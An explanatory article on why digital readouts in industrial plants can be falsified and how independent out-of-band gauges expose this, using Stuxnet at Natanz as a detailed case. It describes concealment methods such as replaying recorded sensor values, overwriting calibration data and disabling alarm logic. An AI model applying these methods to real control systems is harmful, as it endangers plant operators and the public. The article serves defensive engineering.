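# Out-of-band analog instrumentation: checking industrial systems whose digital readouts cannot be trusted

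## How a physical quantity becomes a number on an operator's screen

Out-of-band analog instruments send their readings to a person, or to a device that can stop the process, by a path that the plant's control computers cannot alter. Examples include a pressure gauge with a needle and a float switch wired straight to a pump. Most such instruments are older than the computers, but engineers now have a further reason to keep them. The computers that run a waterworks or a refinery also report on it, so whoever controls them can make a dangerous process look normal. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz.

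The general name for these computers is operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT in its 2023 security guide as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. According to NIST, much of OT developed as owners added computing to older physical plant, often to replace mechanical controls.

An operator in a control room seldom sees the process itself. The number on the screen is the end of a measurement chain. A sensing element responds to a physical quantity, a transmitter turns the response into an electrical signal, a controller turns the signal into a number, and supervisory software collects and displays it. The example of a water tank 10 metres deep shows how each step works and how it can go wrong.

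### From water to current

Suppose the tank has a pressure sensor at the bottom. The water pressure on it is proportional to depth: p = ρgh, where ρ is the density of the water, g the acceleration of gravity and h the depth. Five metres of water give about 49 kilopascals (kPa) and a full tank about 98. The sensor measures only pressure, and the level is inferred from it, so errors can enter even at this stage. If sediment plugs the port between the water and the sensor, it can trap the old pressure, and the sensor keeps registering the old level. The operator's screen then shows the wrong level even though every later step works correctly.

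The transmitter converts the sensor's response into a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). Two settings determine the conversion. The lower range value is the level that corresponds to 4 mA, and the upper range value is the level that corresponds to 20 mA. A transmitter manual on ManualsOnline (2015) gives the example of a 120-gallon tank, with 4 mA for empty and 20 mA for full. For the 10-metre tank, the settings are 0 and 10 metres.

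On that transmitter, both settings are software parameters that a technician can change through HART, a protocol that carries digital messages over the same wires as the current. According to the manual, the lower value can be set above the upper one, and the current then falls as the level rises. If someone swaps the two settings on the 10-metre tank, by mistake or on purpose, 9 metres of water will produce 5.6 mA, which the rest of the chain will convert to a reading of 1 metre.

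Current suits long cable runs because, within limits, the resistance of the wire does not change it. *4 to 20 mA Analog Current Signals*, a tutorial on the engineering site Control.com, explains that the scale starts at 4 mA, a "live zero", so that a true reading of 0% can be distinguished from a failed signal. An empty tank gives 4 mA, while a severed cable gives no current. Damp in a junction box can still divert part of the current and shift the reading slightly. But altering the screen or the supervisory database does not change the current, so anyone who wanted to change it would have to get at the wires, the transmitter or the water.

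### From current to number

At the other end of the loop is the controller, or PLC (programmable logic controller), an industrial computer that reads sensors and commands valves, motors and pumps in real time. It has to undo the transmitter's conversion:

reading = low + (I − 4)/16 × (high − low)

Here I is the current in mA, low and high are the levels someone has configured for 4 and 20 mA, and 16 is the width of the signal range. For the 10-metre tank, a current of 12 mA gives 0 + (12 − 4)/16 × (10 − 0), which is 5 metres. A severed cable gives −2.5 metres, an impossible level, so the controller can easily flag it.

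Changing only the configured value of high changes the reading, even if the water stays at 5 metres and the current at 12 mA. If high becomes 6, the reading drops to 3 metres. If it becomes 20, the half-full tank reads 10 metres.

Real controllers use the same straight line in a slightly different form. *Relating 4 to 20 mA Signals to Instrument Variables*, also on Control.com, describes an Allen-Bradley input card that turns 4 mA into the raw number 3277 and 20 mA into 16384. The control program then multiplies the raw number by a slope and adds an offset. For the 10-metre tank, the formula is raw number × 10/13107 − 2.5, so 12 mA, which the card turns into roughly 9830, again gives 5 metres. *Scaling and the scaling equation*, from the manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, defines the line by two configured pairs, which match a low and a high signal to their engineering values. In both forms,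 the conversion from milliamperes to metres depends only on a few stored numbers. In the Allen-Bradley example, changing the offset from −2.5 to −4.5 would lower every reading by 2 metres.

An engineer can cause this by fitting a transmitter with a different range and forgetting to update the controller. Doing it deliberately to make an abnormal value appear normal is called de-calibration. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) assumes, with some stated uncertainty, that Stuxnet did this to pressure sensors.

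The controller also acts on the number, which makes an error worse. In the control loop that NIST describes, the controller uses the measurement and a set point, the value it should maintain, to send commands to pumps and valves. Suppose high is wrongly set to 5, so that every reading is half the true level, and the controller is meant to run the inlet pump until the water reaches 5 metres. It will fill the tank to the brim, and the screen will then show the target level of 5.0 metres.

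### From memory to screen

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software through which operators watch a process and send it commands. It polls the controllers at intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), logs the values, raises alarms and sends the readings to the display, usually called the human-machine interface (HMI).

SCADA reads a number from the controller's memory, not directly from the instrument. Langner points out that a motor speed held in memory changes only when the control program updates it, so if malicious code suspends that program, the last normal value stays there. Because the speed should be constant, a frozen number looks normal. An experienced operator might be suspicious of a tank level that did not move all day, but probably not of a replay of ordinary daily rises and falls.

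Errors can also enter after the reading leaves the controller. Someone may alter a message on the network, link one tank's symbol to another tank's value, or edit the display. In these cases the controller still has the right level and keeps running the tank properly, at least until an operator acts on what the screen shows.

The reading also travels beyond the control room. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, sorts a plant into levels: field devices at level 0, controllers at level 1, SCADA and displays at level 2, site-wide systems such as historians (databases of past readings) at level 3, and business networks above. It places predictive models at level 2, where they check SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble, and at level 3, where they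 use historian data to forecast maintenance. A wrong water level in the controller's memory reaches all the systems above it, including these models, because none of them measures the water independently.

The table follows 9 metres of water through the chain under different faults.

| What goes wrong | Pressure at sensor | Current in loop | Level in controller | Level on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
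| Nothing | 88 kPa | 18.4 mA | 9.0 m | 9.0 m |
| Sediment traps the pressure from an earlier level of 5 m | 49 kPa | 12.0 mA | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| The transmitter has an upper range value of 20 m instead of 10 m | 88 kPa | 11.2 mA | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| The controller has a high value of 5 m instead of 10 m | 88 kPa | 18.4 mA | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| An altered display shows a fixed 5 m | 88 kPa | 18.4 mA | 9.0 m | 5.0 m |

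An error carries forward to the screen but does not affect earlier steps. A technician who measures the loop current would therefore detect the altered controller or the altered display, because the meter would read 18.4 mA, which corresponds to 9 metres. With a plugged port or a wrongly configured transmitter, the meter would match the screen, and somebody would have to look at the water itself to find the error.

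### Why a digital alarm stays silent

A high-level alarm set at 8.5 metres works in software by comparing the tank's current reading with that stored limit. If the controller's high value is 5, the largest reading the formula can produce at 20 mA is 5 metres, and the alarm cannot sound however much water is in the tank. The alarm itself still works, and would sound if an engineer tested it by typing in a level of 8.6 metres. AutomationForum's *Introduction to Transmitter Calibration Calculator* warns technicians about the accidental version of this error, in which a wrong range leaves an alarm threshold that no longer represents the actual process condition. More software alarms on the same reading would not help, because they would all have the same error.

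An attacker can also target the alarm itself. The FBI advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with six other US government bodies, describes intrusions at water, energy and local government sites. The attackers changed controller programs and manipulated the data on operators' displays. Their changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without alerting operators. At one site, the malicious program kept the logic that downstream functions needed but added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, also lists software-based tampering with sensors among the reported disruptions.

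Day-to-day operation is unlikely to reveal such a change. A disabled alarm, for example, is as silent as a working one when conditions are normal. CISA's *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)* points out that protective functions are generally dormant, so reporting can appear fine after someone has altered them.

### Control systems and protection systems

Industrial engineers have long separated running a process from stopping it. Langner distinguishes production systems, which run the process, from protection systems, which have no role in normal operation but are meant to catch abnormalities before they wreck equipment or endanger people. In the tank example, the control system keeps the water near 5 metres, and a protection system might cut power to the inlet pump if the water reaches 9.5 metres.

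This helps against a false reading only if the protection system has its own way of measuring the level. If it takes the number from the controller's memory, it gets the same 4.5 metres and leaves the pump running. NIST notes that safety instrumented systems, a formal class of protection with their own sensors and logic, were historically separate from the control system both physically and logically, but that some modern designs communicate with it or combine the two functions. Protective equipment can also run software. The protection system at Natanz ran on programmable controllers, which the early version of Stuxnet infected. It is therefore worth checking how any particular protection system gets its measurements.

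### A blank screen and a false one

Attackers can prevent operators from seeing the true state of a process in two ways, both listed in the catalogue of attack techniques published by MITRE, a US research organisation. *Loss of View* (2020) covers a sustained or permanent loss of reporting, which leaves the screen blank or visibly out of date and requires someone to intervene at the equipment by hand. *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers a false view, in which the screen shows plausible values while the process is in a very different state.

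Loss of view can itself do harm. From 27 July 2026, attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of internet-facing controllers at American water utilities. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents in at least seven states, with loss of monitoring and control. Some utilities had flooding or lost pressure, and low pressure can let untreated ground water seep into the pipes. How badly a utility fared depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation. But people could at least tell that something was wrong. *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, from the security professionals' association ASIS, reports that public works staff in Braham, Minnesota, noticed that the well supplying the town's water tower was malfunctioning and isolated the affected system.

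A false view, unlike a blank screen, gives operators no reason to check the tank in person. Nobody drives out to inspect a tank that appears to be at 5 metres, so the deception can last until someone notices a physical sign, such as water running down the outside. A false view can also lead operators to do damage themselves. According to NIST, attackers may send operators inaccurate information either to disguise unauthorised changes or to provoke inappropriate actions. A false reading of 9.8 metres would lead a conscientious operator to open the drain on a tank that was already low, and better training would only make the operator respond faster. A false view is therefore generally worse than a blank screen, though not always. A few minutes of false readings on a tank with a good overflow pipe may matter less than a week of blank screens at an unattended pumping station.

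The categories overlap a little in practice. MITRE lists the Iranian-affiliated campaign under loss of view, although manipulated displays would ordinarily be called a false view.

### Analog signals and out-of-band paths

One of MITRE's recommended remedies for a false view is an out-of-band channel to validate the data from the primary one. "Out-of-band" describes a path that the control system cannot alter. People often confuse it with "analog", which describes a signal that varies continuously with the quantity it represents, as a current or the angle of a needle does.

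The 4–20 mA current from the tank is analog but not out-of-band, because it runs into the controller, whose software determines the number that anyone sees. A camera aimed at a glass level tube is digital but out-of-band if it sends its pictures over its own cellular link to someone outside the plant. The glass tube is both analog and out-of-band when a person standing beside it reads the level directly.

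An out-of-band measurement must leave the chain before the first part that an attacker can alter. A spare communication link does not achieve this on its own. MITRE suggests 3G or 4G as a backup for operators who have lost their view of the process, and such a link may well restore it. But if the link reads the tank level from the controller's memory, it will deliver the same 4.5 metres.

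## Why the Natanz operators saw normal readings

The plant at Natanz, in central Iran, enriches uranium in centrifuges. Uranium hexafluoride gas enters a tall, thin rotor that spins about a thousand times a second in a near vacuum. The heavier uranium atoms drift towards the wall, and the plant draws off gas that is slightly richer in the lighter atoms, which reactors and bombs need. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so in the years of the attacks Iran piped 164 of them together in 15 stages to form a cascade. Fresh gas entered at the tenth stage, enriched gas left at one end and depleted gas left at the other.

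Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was fragile. It was derived from a European design of around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen, and Langner judges that Iran never got it to run reliably. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, put the normal failure rate at up to ten per cent a year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Iran could tolerate this because it made centrifuges faster than they broke.

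When a centrifuge rotor crashes, most of its energy turns into heat, and a pulse of hot gas runs down the pipes and can disable other machines. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes how Iran guarded against this. Every centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves, and if the vibration reached a dangerous level, the control system closed the valves within milliseconds to isolate the machine. But if several machines in one stage were isolated, gas backed up behind them and the pressure rose. Iran therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve, which a small pressure controller opened whenever the stage pressure passed a set point, and the surplus gas went into a dump system.

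Together these parts made up the Cascade Protection System, which ran on large Siemens controllers that each handled up to six cascades. A separate Centrifuge Drive System, on smaller Siemens controllers, set the rotor speeds through frequency converters, which are power supplies that control a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current. Stuxnet attacked the Cascade Protection System first and the Centrifuge Drive System later.

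Langner compares Natanz with a photograph of a cascade belonging to Urenco, a European company that ran basically the same design. The Urenco cascade has no valves and hardly any cabling, whereas Natanz looked to Langner like an intensive care unit. The extra equipment kept bad centrifuges running, but it also meant that the staff learned about the process almost entirely through programmable devices. Their main screen showed a pressure for each stage and a dot for each centrifuge, green for running and grey for isolated. Grey dots were common enough to appear in official press photographs from 2008.

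### The overpressure attack

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. The attackers got in through people who had legitimate access, probably by infecting the portable computers or USB sticks that engineers used to configure the controllers. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reports from interviews with unnamed officials that the United States and Israel developed the malware together. Most of what is known about how it worked comes from later analysis of the code, chiefly by Langner and by Symantec, which published its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* in 2011.

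Somebody submitted the oldest known version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, and no anti-virus company understood what it was. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and two colleagues at the same security company, gave the fullest description of its behaviour more than five years later.

At first the code only monitored the system. It went further only after certain conditions were met, including that the valves had not moved for 300 successive readings, that most pressures were in the expected range, and that either one cascade had been running for more than 35 days or all the cascades had run for a combined total of more than 297 days. McDonald and colleagues estimate that this stage could take about 30 days. The code then copied the controller's inputs, such as pressures and valve positions, once a second for 21 seconds, and the attack began.

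From that moment the controller's legitimate program received the recording, in a loop, instead of live values. It kept running normally and passed the recorded pressures to the SCADA screens. Because these pressures were within normal limits, they triggered no software alarm. The program's commands to the valves had no effect, because the malicious code intercepted them. This technique, called record-and-replay, required no tampering with the SCADA software, which displayed what the controller supplied.

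The recording lasted 21 seconds, the figure given by Langner, the 2011 dossier, and McDonald and colleagues. Some prominent accounts say it lasted weeks. In *Fully Operational*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, the journalist Zetter (2025) describes 30 days of recording that the code then fed to the monitoring stations, and Sanger writes that the code lurked for weeks while recording normal operations. These accounts most likely merge the recording with the month-long waiting period.

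Such a short loop is convincing only if the process barely changes, which is probably why the code required the cascade to settle first. Even then, the loop would have repeated about 350 times in a two-hour attack, and a calculation on the logged values could in principle detect the exact repetition.

While the screens showed the recording, the code closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked. It shut off the first two and last two stages completely and left the feed stage open, so gas kept flowing in and could not get out. The code ended this phase after about two hours, or sooner if the pressure near the feed stage exceeded five times its expected value. It then opened most of a second set of valves for about three minutes, which the Institute for Science and International Security thinks may have emptied the gas into the dump system. It kept replaying the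 recording and blocked all changes for another seven minutes. The high pressure had probably gone by the time the operators saw live values again.

A fivefold rise in pressure is enough to threaten the rotors. The institute's theoretical analysis gives a normal gas pressure of 20 to 30 torr at the rotor wall (one atmosphere is 760 torr). Five times that is 100 to 150 torr, and at 27°C uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr. An uneven crust on the wall of a spinning rotor can unbalance it until it damages its bearings or hits the casing. Langner doubts that the attackers wanted to go that far, because solidifying gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. On this reading, the attackers meant to strain the rotors so that they broke early, perhaps weeks after the attack.

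### How the exhaust valves stayed shut

Replaying normal readings inside the main controller was not enough for the attackers, because the small pressure controllers that operated the exhaust valves had their own connection to the sensors. A pressure controller that registered the real rise in pressure would have opened its valve and let the gas out, regardless of the readings in the main controller.

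Langner attributes the normal readings to de-calibration. Pressure sensors are slightly inaccurate, so the pressure controller stores correction data that match each incoming signal to a true pressure. If malicious code overwrites those data, the controller can convert every signal into a normal pressure. In an extreme version of the previous section's water tank example, both low and high are set to 5 metres. The formula becomes 5 + (I − 4)/16 × (5 − 5), so every current between 4 and 20 mA gives a reading of exactly 5 metres and the controller does not respond to changes in the water level.

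This remains an assumption. The code may instead have simply commanded the valves to stay closed. Langner bases the assumption on the attack code and on a plant screen that appears to show each exhaust valve in a closed loop with its own pressure controller, but nobody has published the settings of an affected device. The assumption also covers six other pressure controllers, at the points where gas entered and left. Otherwise, with the flow blocked, they would have registered a critically high pressure at the feed and low pressures at the exits, and the system would have shut the main feed valves and raised an alarm.

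### The rotor-speed attack

In 2009 a new version of Stuxnet targeted the Centrifuge Drive System instead of the pressure. Langner describes its attack routine as much simpler and much less stealthy.

Symantec reconstructed the timetable of the attack. The code first checked that the controller was connected to at least 33 frequency converters from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. It then counted the converters' reports of frequencies between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) until it had enough, which took about 13 days. Next it set the frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it began a 50-minute attack in which it ordered 2 Hz and ended by returning the frequency to 1,064 Hz. After that the two attacks alternated, with roughly 27 days between them.

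The rotor makes one turn per cycle, so multiplying by 60 gives revolutions per minute (rpm): 84,600 for the fast episode and 120 for the slow one. Langner takes 63,000 rpm as the normal speed, from a confession that Khan made in 2004. The overspeed is therefore 84,600/63,000 = 1.34, or 34 per cent. The stress on the rotor rises faster than that. In a thin spinning tube it is

σ = ρv²

where ρ is the density of the wall material and v the speed at which the wall moves. Squaring 1.34 gives 1.80, an increase of 80 per cent. It may have been worse in practice. Albright and colleagues report that Iran often ran its centrifuges at only 1,007 Hz to reduce breakages, and from there a jump to 1,410 Hz nearly doubles the stress. They calculate a wall speed of 443 metres per second at 1,410 Hz, while the aluminium rotor can stand at most 440 to 450.

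Slowing down does harm in another way. The IR-1's working speed is above several resonances, speeds at which the rotor briefly shakes violently and can break. A rotor that slows almost to a stop and then speeds up again passes through each resonance twice.

These are all speeds the code commanded, and no measurement of the actual speeds has come to light. Albright and colleagues point out that 15 minutes may have been too short for a rotor to reach 1,410 Hz, although they think the speeds it did reach may have been enough to destroy it. They also suggest that the slow episode may have slowed the rotors by less than 200 Hz. Langner, by contrast, describes the episode as bringing the centrifuges basically to a stop. If the drop was less than 200 Hz, the rotors may have passed through few of the resonances and suffered much less damage.

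### Replayed or frozen speeds

Symantec and Langner agree that an operator watching the rotor speeds would have seen normal values during these episodes, but they explain it differently. According to Symantec, Stuxnet had recorded the earlier frequencies and played them back to WinCC, a Siemens SCADA product. The playback went through a doctored copy of the library file that Siemens software on a Windows computer uses to communicate with controllers. Langner calls replay in this attack the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet, and says SCADA kept reading the frozen values that the suspended program had left in the controller's memory.

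Langner objects that the replay that worked on the large controllers would not have worked on the smaller ones, and that the attackers had little need to replay a value that should not change anyway. But he is describing the controller's memory, while Symantec is describing a Windows computer further along the measurement chain. The small controller's limits therefore do not by themselves rule out a playback on that computer.

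The frozen value is still a safer explanation than playback. Symantec also found that Stuxnet halted the original program during the attack, which alone would have left the old speeds in memory. Playback is an additional claim, covered in one short paragraph of the dossier, and it could have had an effect only if Natanz used WinCC to monitor the drives. Langner could not find a WinCC screen in any footage of the control rooms, though there may have been one elsewhere in the plant. Zetter testified that both attacks used playback and that the second version recorded for 26 days, which is close to the time Symantec says the code spent counting reports before its next attack.

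Stuxnet also hid its changes to the controller's program from engineers who checked it through an infected computer. The doctored library file showed them a clean copy of the program. If they loaded fresh code, the file infected that code on its way to the controller.

The malware also interfered with shutting down the machines. Controllers of this type can run a special routine every tenth of a second for events that need an immediate response. Symantec found that Stuxnet blocked the original version of this routine during the attack. Symantec assumed, without having seen the Iranian program, that the routine contained Iran's emergency shutdown. If it did, operators who noticed something wrong could not have shut the system down safely. Albright and colleagues add that the attack switched off the frequency converters' own warnings and safety controls.

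The Cascade Protection System, however, kept working. Langner found no attempt to disable it in the rotor-speed attack, even though the attackers already had code to do so from the earlier attack. Symantec likewise told Albright and colleagues that it had found nothing in the malware to stop the plant from dumping its gas. So when a rotor cracked, the vibration sensor would have registered it, the valves would have closed, and a dot on the screen would have turned grey. The operators had accurate reports of the failures but a false reading of the rotor speed that was causing them.

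### Evidence that the malware could not alter

The most direct evidence of the second attack was its sound. Langner thinks experienced staff would have noticed 164 centrifuges slowing almost to a stop and speeding up again, provided they took off their protective headsets in the cascade hall. The size of the pitch change supports this, if the hum's pitch follows the rotor speed. Going from 1,064 to 1,410 Hz raises a note by nearly five semitones, about the first interval of "Here Comes the Bride". Even a slowdown of only 150 Hz, consistent with the cautious estimate, would lower it by two or three. The overpressure attack probably caused no audible change, because the rotors kept their speed and the extra gas was sealed inside the pipes.

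Software could not alter the evidence of broken centrifuges either, but that evidence was hard to interpret. Citing communications that the United States intercepted, Sanger reports that the failures of 2008 mystified the Iranians. When a few machines broke, they closed down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and officials told Sanger that Iran dismissed staff. Sanger adds in *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (2012) that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing. The machines broke often anyway, so a few more breakages were as consistent with bad parts or clumsy assembly as with an attack. To identify the cause, the engineers needed the true pressure and speed at the time of the failure.

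The Natanz operators may have tried to check the plant without relying on its instruments. Sanger reports a rumor at the IAEA that the Iranians had come to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. The story is second-hand, but it describes an out-of-band path, since malware in a controller cannot change what a person says over a radio.

In footage of the plant, Langner identified pressure controllers with digital displays that showed the pressure and the set point. A watcher on the plant floor could have compared these displays with the control room's figures. But the overpressure attack probably de-calibrated these controllers, and their displays normally show the pressure after the sensor signal has been converted. The watcher would therefore most likely have read out a normal pressure and confirmed the control room's false one.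 This inference rests on Langner's assumption that the controllers were de-calibrated, and no published evidence shows what the displays read during an attack. If the code instead commanded the exhaust valves directly, the displays may have been accurate.

The IAEA's inspectors provided another check, which did not depend on Iran's controllers. They visited regularly, counted the installed centrifuges and had cameras in the plant to record what happened between visits. The IAEA published the counts only once a quarter, far too seldom to protect a rotor, but they are the main basis for estimating the damage.

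### How much damage Stuxnet did

In November 2009 the inspectors counted 8,692 centrifuges at the plant, the highest number up to then. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues conclude that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the plant's total.

Albright and colleagues regard Stuxnet as a reasonable explanation for the loss of centrifuges, but they call their assessment preliminary. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also explain the loss, although not why the machines ran for so long before they failed. The researchers also could not confirm that the plant used the makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet targeted. The output of enriched uranium even rose in the same quarter, though it stayed well below what the centrifuges should have produced.

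Sanger gives almost the same number, just under 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning, but dates the loss to the weeks after Stuxnet became public in the summer of 2010. The inspectors' reports show that the machines were disconnected about half a year earlier. Counts made at the time deserve more weight than the recollections of unnamed officials, who may have confused two episodes. At the end of 2010, Langner's firm, the Langner Group, expected the true figure to be much higher than 984. By 2013 Langner accepted that Stuxnet had not destroyed a substantial number of centrifuges, and argued that the attackers had never meant it to.

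Evidence for the overpressure attack is even weaker. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that each episode could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges, about 18 per cent of a cascade. Up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's first phase, but the institute notes that incompetent operation would explain this equally well. Through most of 2007 and again from late 2008, the plant also used unusually large amounts of gas for the enriched uranium it produced. McDonald and colleagues leave open whether the attack succeeded, and take the later change of method as a sign that it had not fully met the attackers' goals.

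Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme rest more on judgement than on measurement. Sanger reports internal US government estimates of 18 months to two years, which other experts doubted. Langner also estimates two years, but warns that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected and that the problems of 2009 could have had a completely different cause. The public evidence seems compatible with anything from almost no effect to a two-year delay.

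The stock of spare machines helps explain why the attackers worked so hard to stay hidden. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage. Langner projected that destroying every running machine at once would have set Iran back no more than the same two years, and it would have revealed the attack. Steady, unexplained failures caused as much delay and made the engineers doubt their own competence.

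Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. The figure is an expert's guess with no breakdown behind it, but the design of the overpressure attack makes it believable. Closing valves is easy, and the long wait, the recording, the intercepted commands and the false calibration all served to hide the attack. An attacker who did not mind being caught could leave out most of these measures, and Langner expects imitators to do so. An independent gauge would be a serious obstacle to an attacker who needs secrecy, because it could defeat the concealment, which is the most expensive part of the work.

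### Instruments that would have exposed the attacks

The obvious choice for detecting the overpressure attack is a near-vacuum pressure gauge on the stage piping, with its own sensing element and display. The gauge's reading would have climbed towards five times normal during the hours when the screen was showing the recording.

A cheaper test might have worked with the instruments already in place. If Langner is right about the de-calibration, the pressure sensors were accurate throughout, and the readings became false only in the pressure controller. A technician with a meter on the cable between a sensor and the controller would have seen the signal rise while the display stayed the same. This is the same check as measuring the loop current on the water tank.

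Pressure gauges would not have revealed the second attack until rotors began to break. Detecting it earlier required measuring speed, most simply with a frequency meter on the cable from a converter to its motor. The meter would have shown the supply rising far above its usual 1,064 Hz or so, then falling far below it a month later. A microphone connected to a stand-alone frequency display could have detected the same changes without touching the wiring. Many frequency converters also have a small panel that shows their output. If the Natanz converters had them, checking a panel might have been enough, since neither Langner nor Symantec describes any tampering with one.

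The table compares these sources of information. Apart from the first row, its entries are inferences from the published analyses.

| Source of information | During the overpressure attack | During the rotor-speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room screens | Normal pressures, from the 21-second recording | Normal speed, frozen or replayed |
| Displays on the pressure controllers | Probably a false normal pressure | An accurate pressure, near normal until rotors broke |
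| Meter on the pressure sensor's cable | Rising signal | Near-normal signal until rotors broke |
| Frequency meter on a motor's cable | Normal frequency | Far too high, or far too low |
| Sound in the cascade hall | Probably unchanged | Clear change of pitch |

Someone or something would also have had to check the instrument at the right time. The overspeed lasted 15 minutes and recurred only about every 54 days, so a technician who read the meter once a shift would very probably have missed it. A meter that stored its highest reading or sounded an alarm would have been far more useful.

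If the bell had rung, the operators would probably have blamed the new meter first, since its reading differed from every screen in the plant. A second alarm some weeks later, or the same reading on two cascades, would have been harder to dismiss. Langner believes that experienced control engineers could have discovered the suspended program with their ordinary diagnostic tools, but would first have needed a clue that something was wrong with the rotor speed. An independent speed reading would have given them that clue and turned their attention from bearings and assembly to the controllers.

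A warning would probably have come too late to save the rotors in the first episode, because it would not have slowed the motors, but it would have helped operators stop the monthly repetitions. A single gauge would not have protected the plant from attackers who knew it so well. They exploited two physical weaknesses, so a plant with independent pressure gauges but no independent speed measurement would still have been open to the second attack.

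## What makes one measurement independent of another

If Langner is right that the attack on Natanz de-calibrated its pressure sensors, someone reading the pressure on the plant floor would have seen the same false value as the control room. Agreement between two readings is good evidence only if whatever makes one false would probably not affect the other.

To test whether any two readings are independent, an engineer can list everything, other than the physical quantity itself, that would change both readings if altered. The list may include the sensing element, the calibration, the power supply, the logic, the display, and the people or software that maintain them. The second measurement is independent only of what is not on the list. It is out-of-band if the control system, or anyone who has taken it over, cannot alter anything on the list.

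The list includes devices that affect readings only indirectly. An engineer's laptop belongs on it if it configures both the controller and a second instrument, because malicious code on the laptop can falsify both readings.

Suppose a 10-metre water tank has a pressure sensor, and the owner adds a second one that feeds the same controller. A fault in the controller, its program, its power supply or the screen could make both readings wrong, and so could any laptop that can reload the program. If the owner instead adds a glass level tube with its own opening into the tank, only a few things, such as a hard frost, could make both readings wrong. If the tube and the sensor share one opening, sediment could also affect both by plugging it.

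The industrial security podcast Unsolicited Response lists five places where false sensor data can enter: the sensor, the network between sensor and controller, the controller, its link to the supervisory computers, and the supervisory software. Measurements can also share parts outside this chain, such as their mounting. At the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri, the level sensors read too low after the attachments holding them to the wall broke. According to Control Global, a trade magazine for process control, this led directly to the reservoir overfilling and the dam collapsing. More sensors on the same mounting would probably have had the same error.

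The test is stricter than the usual definition of an out-of-band channel. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* contrasts such channels with those that carry routine operational traffic, and even counts the US Postal Service as one. But NIST is concerned with delivering things like passwords and security updates safely, not with how a message's contents were obtained. A letter reporting a wrong level from the controller's memory would still meet NIST's definition.

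### Redundant, analog and out-of-band

Redundancy means having more than one device for the same job, so that the job continues if one fails. PI Process Instrumentation's *Trusted measurements help ensure performance, part 2* recommends a cheap version for temperature. Two sensors sit in one thermowell, a protective tube that projects into the process, and feed a single transmitter, which raises an alarm if their readings differ. The article says this gives "extremely high trust" in the result.

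That is reasonable for ordinary faults because, according to the article, most temperature measurements fail at the sensor, the part most exposed to the process. But the two sensors share the thermowell, the transmitter, the cable and everything beyond it. Someone who changed the transmitter's range would falsify the temperature reading without setting off the alarm, because the sensors would still agree.

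Voting has a similar limit. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, suggest taking several feedback signals and trusting any two out of three that agree. This deals well with one bad sensor, but if the vote takes place inside the controller, malicious code there can ignore the result. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, state that redundant sensors help to isolate faults and attacks provided that the attacker does not hit all of them at once. An attacker inside a controller that receives all three signals can hit all three at once.

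Separate processors are better than one, but they may still fail together if they run identical software. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, modelled eight identical processors in a digital system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In their model, 42.9 per cent of a processor's software failures affect all eight processors, and only 0.3 per cent affect that processor alone. For hardware failures, the figures are 4.5 per cent and about 83 per cent. According to *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021), most redundant designs use similar digital platforms or software.

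These percentages come from analysts' scores for features such as separation and testing, not from records of failures, and the model assumes no diversity in the software. Bao and colleagues also found that shared software failures added little to the risk of the whole shutdown system failing, partly because the components are so reliable. That finding is less reassuring about attacks than about accidents, because an attacker who finds a flaw in one processor can deliberately use it on all eight.

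An analog signal may be just as exposed to tampering. *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) describes a large battery whose temperature sensor sends a 4–20 mA current to the battery management system, the computer that supervises the cells. The computer stores the temperature, compares it with a stored limit and disconnects the battery module if it is too hot. An attacker who controls the computer can change both the stored temperature and the limit.

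They therefore propose adding an "out-of-band thermostat" on or near the module. It trips at a slightly higher temperature and disconnects the module without going through the computer. It is independent mainly because it has its own sensing element and its own path to the switch. It can also be a simple mechanical device, which helps but is not essential.

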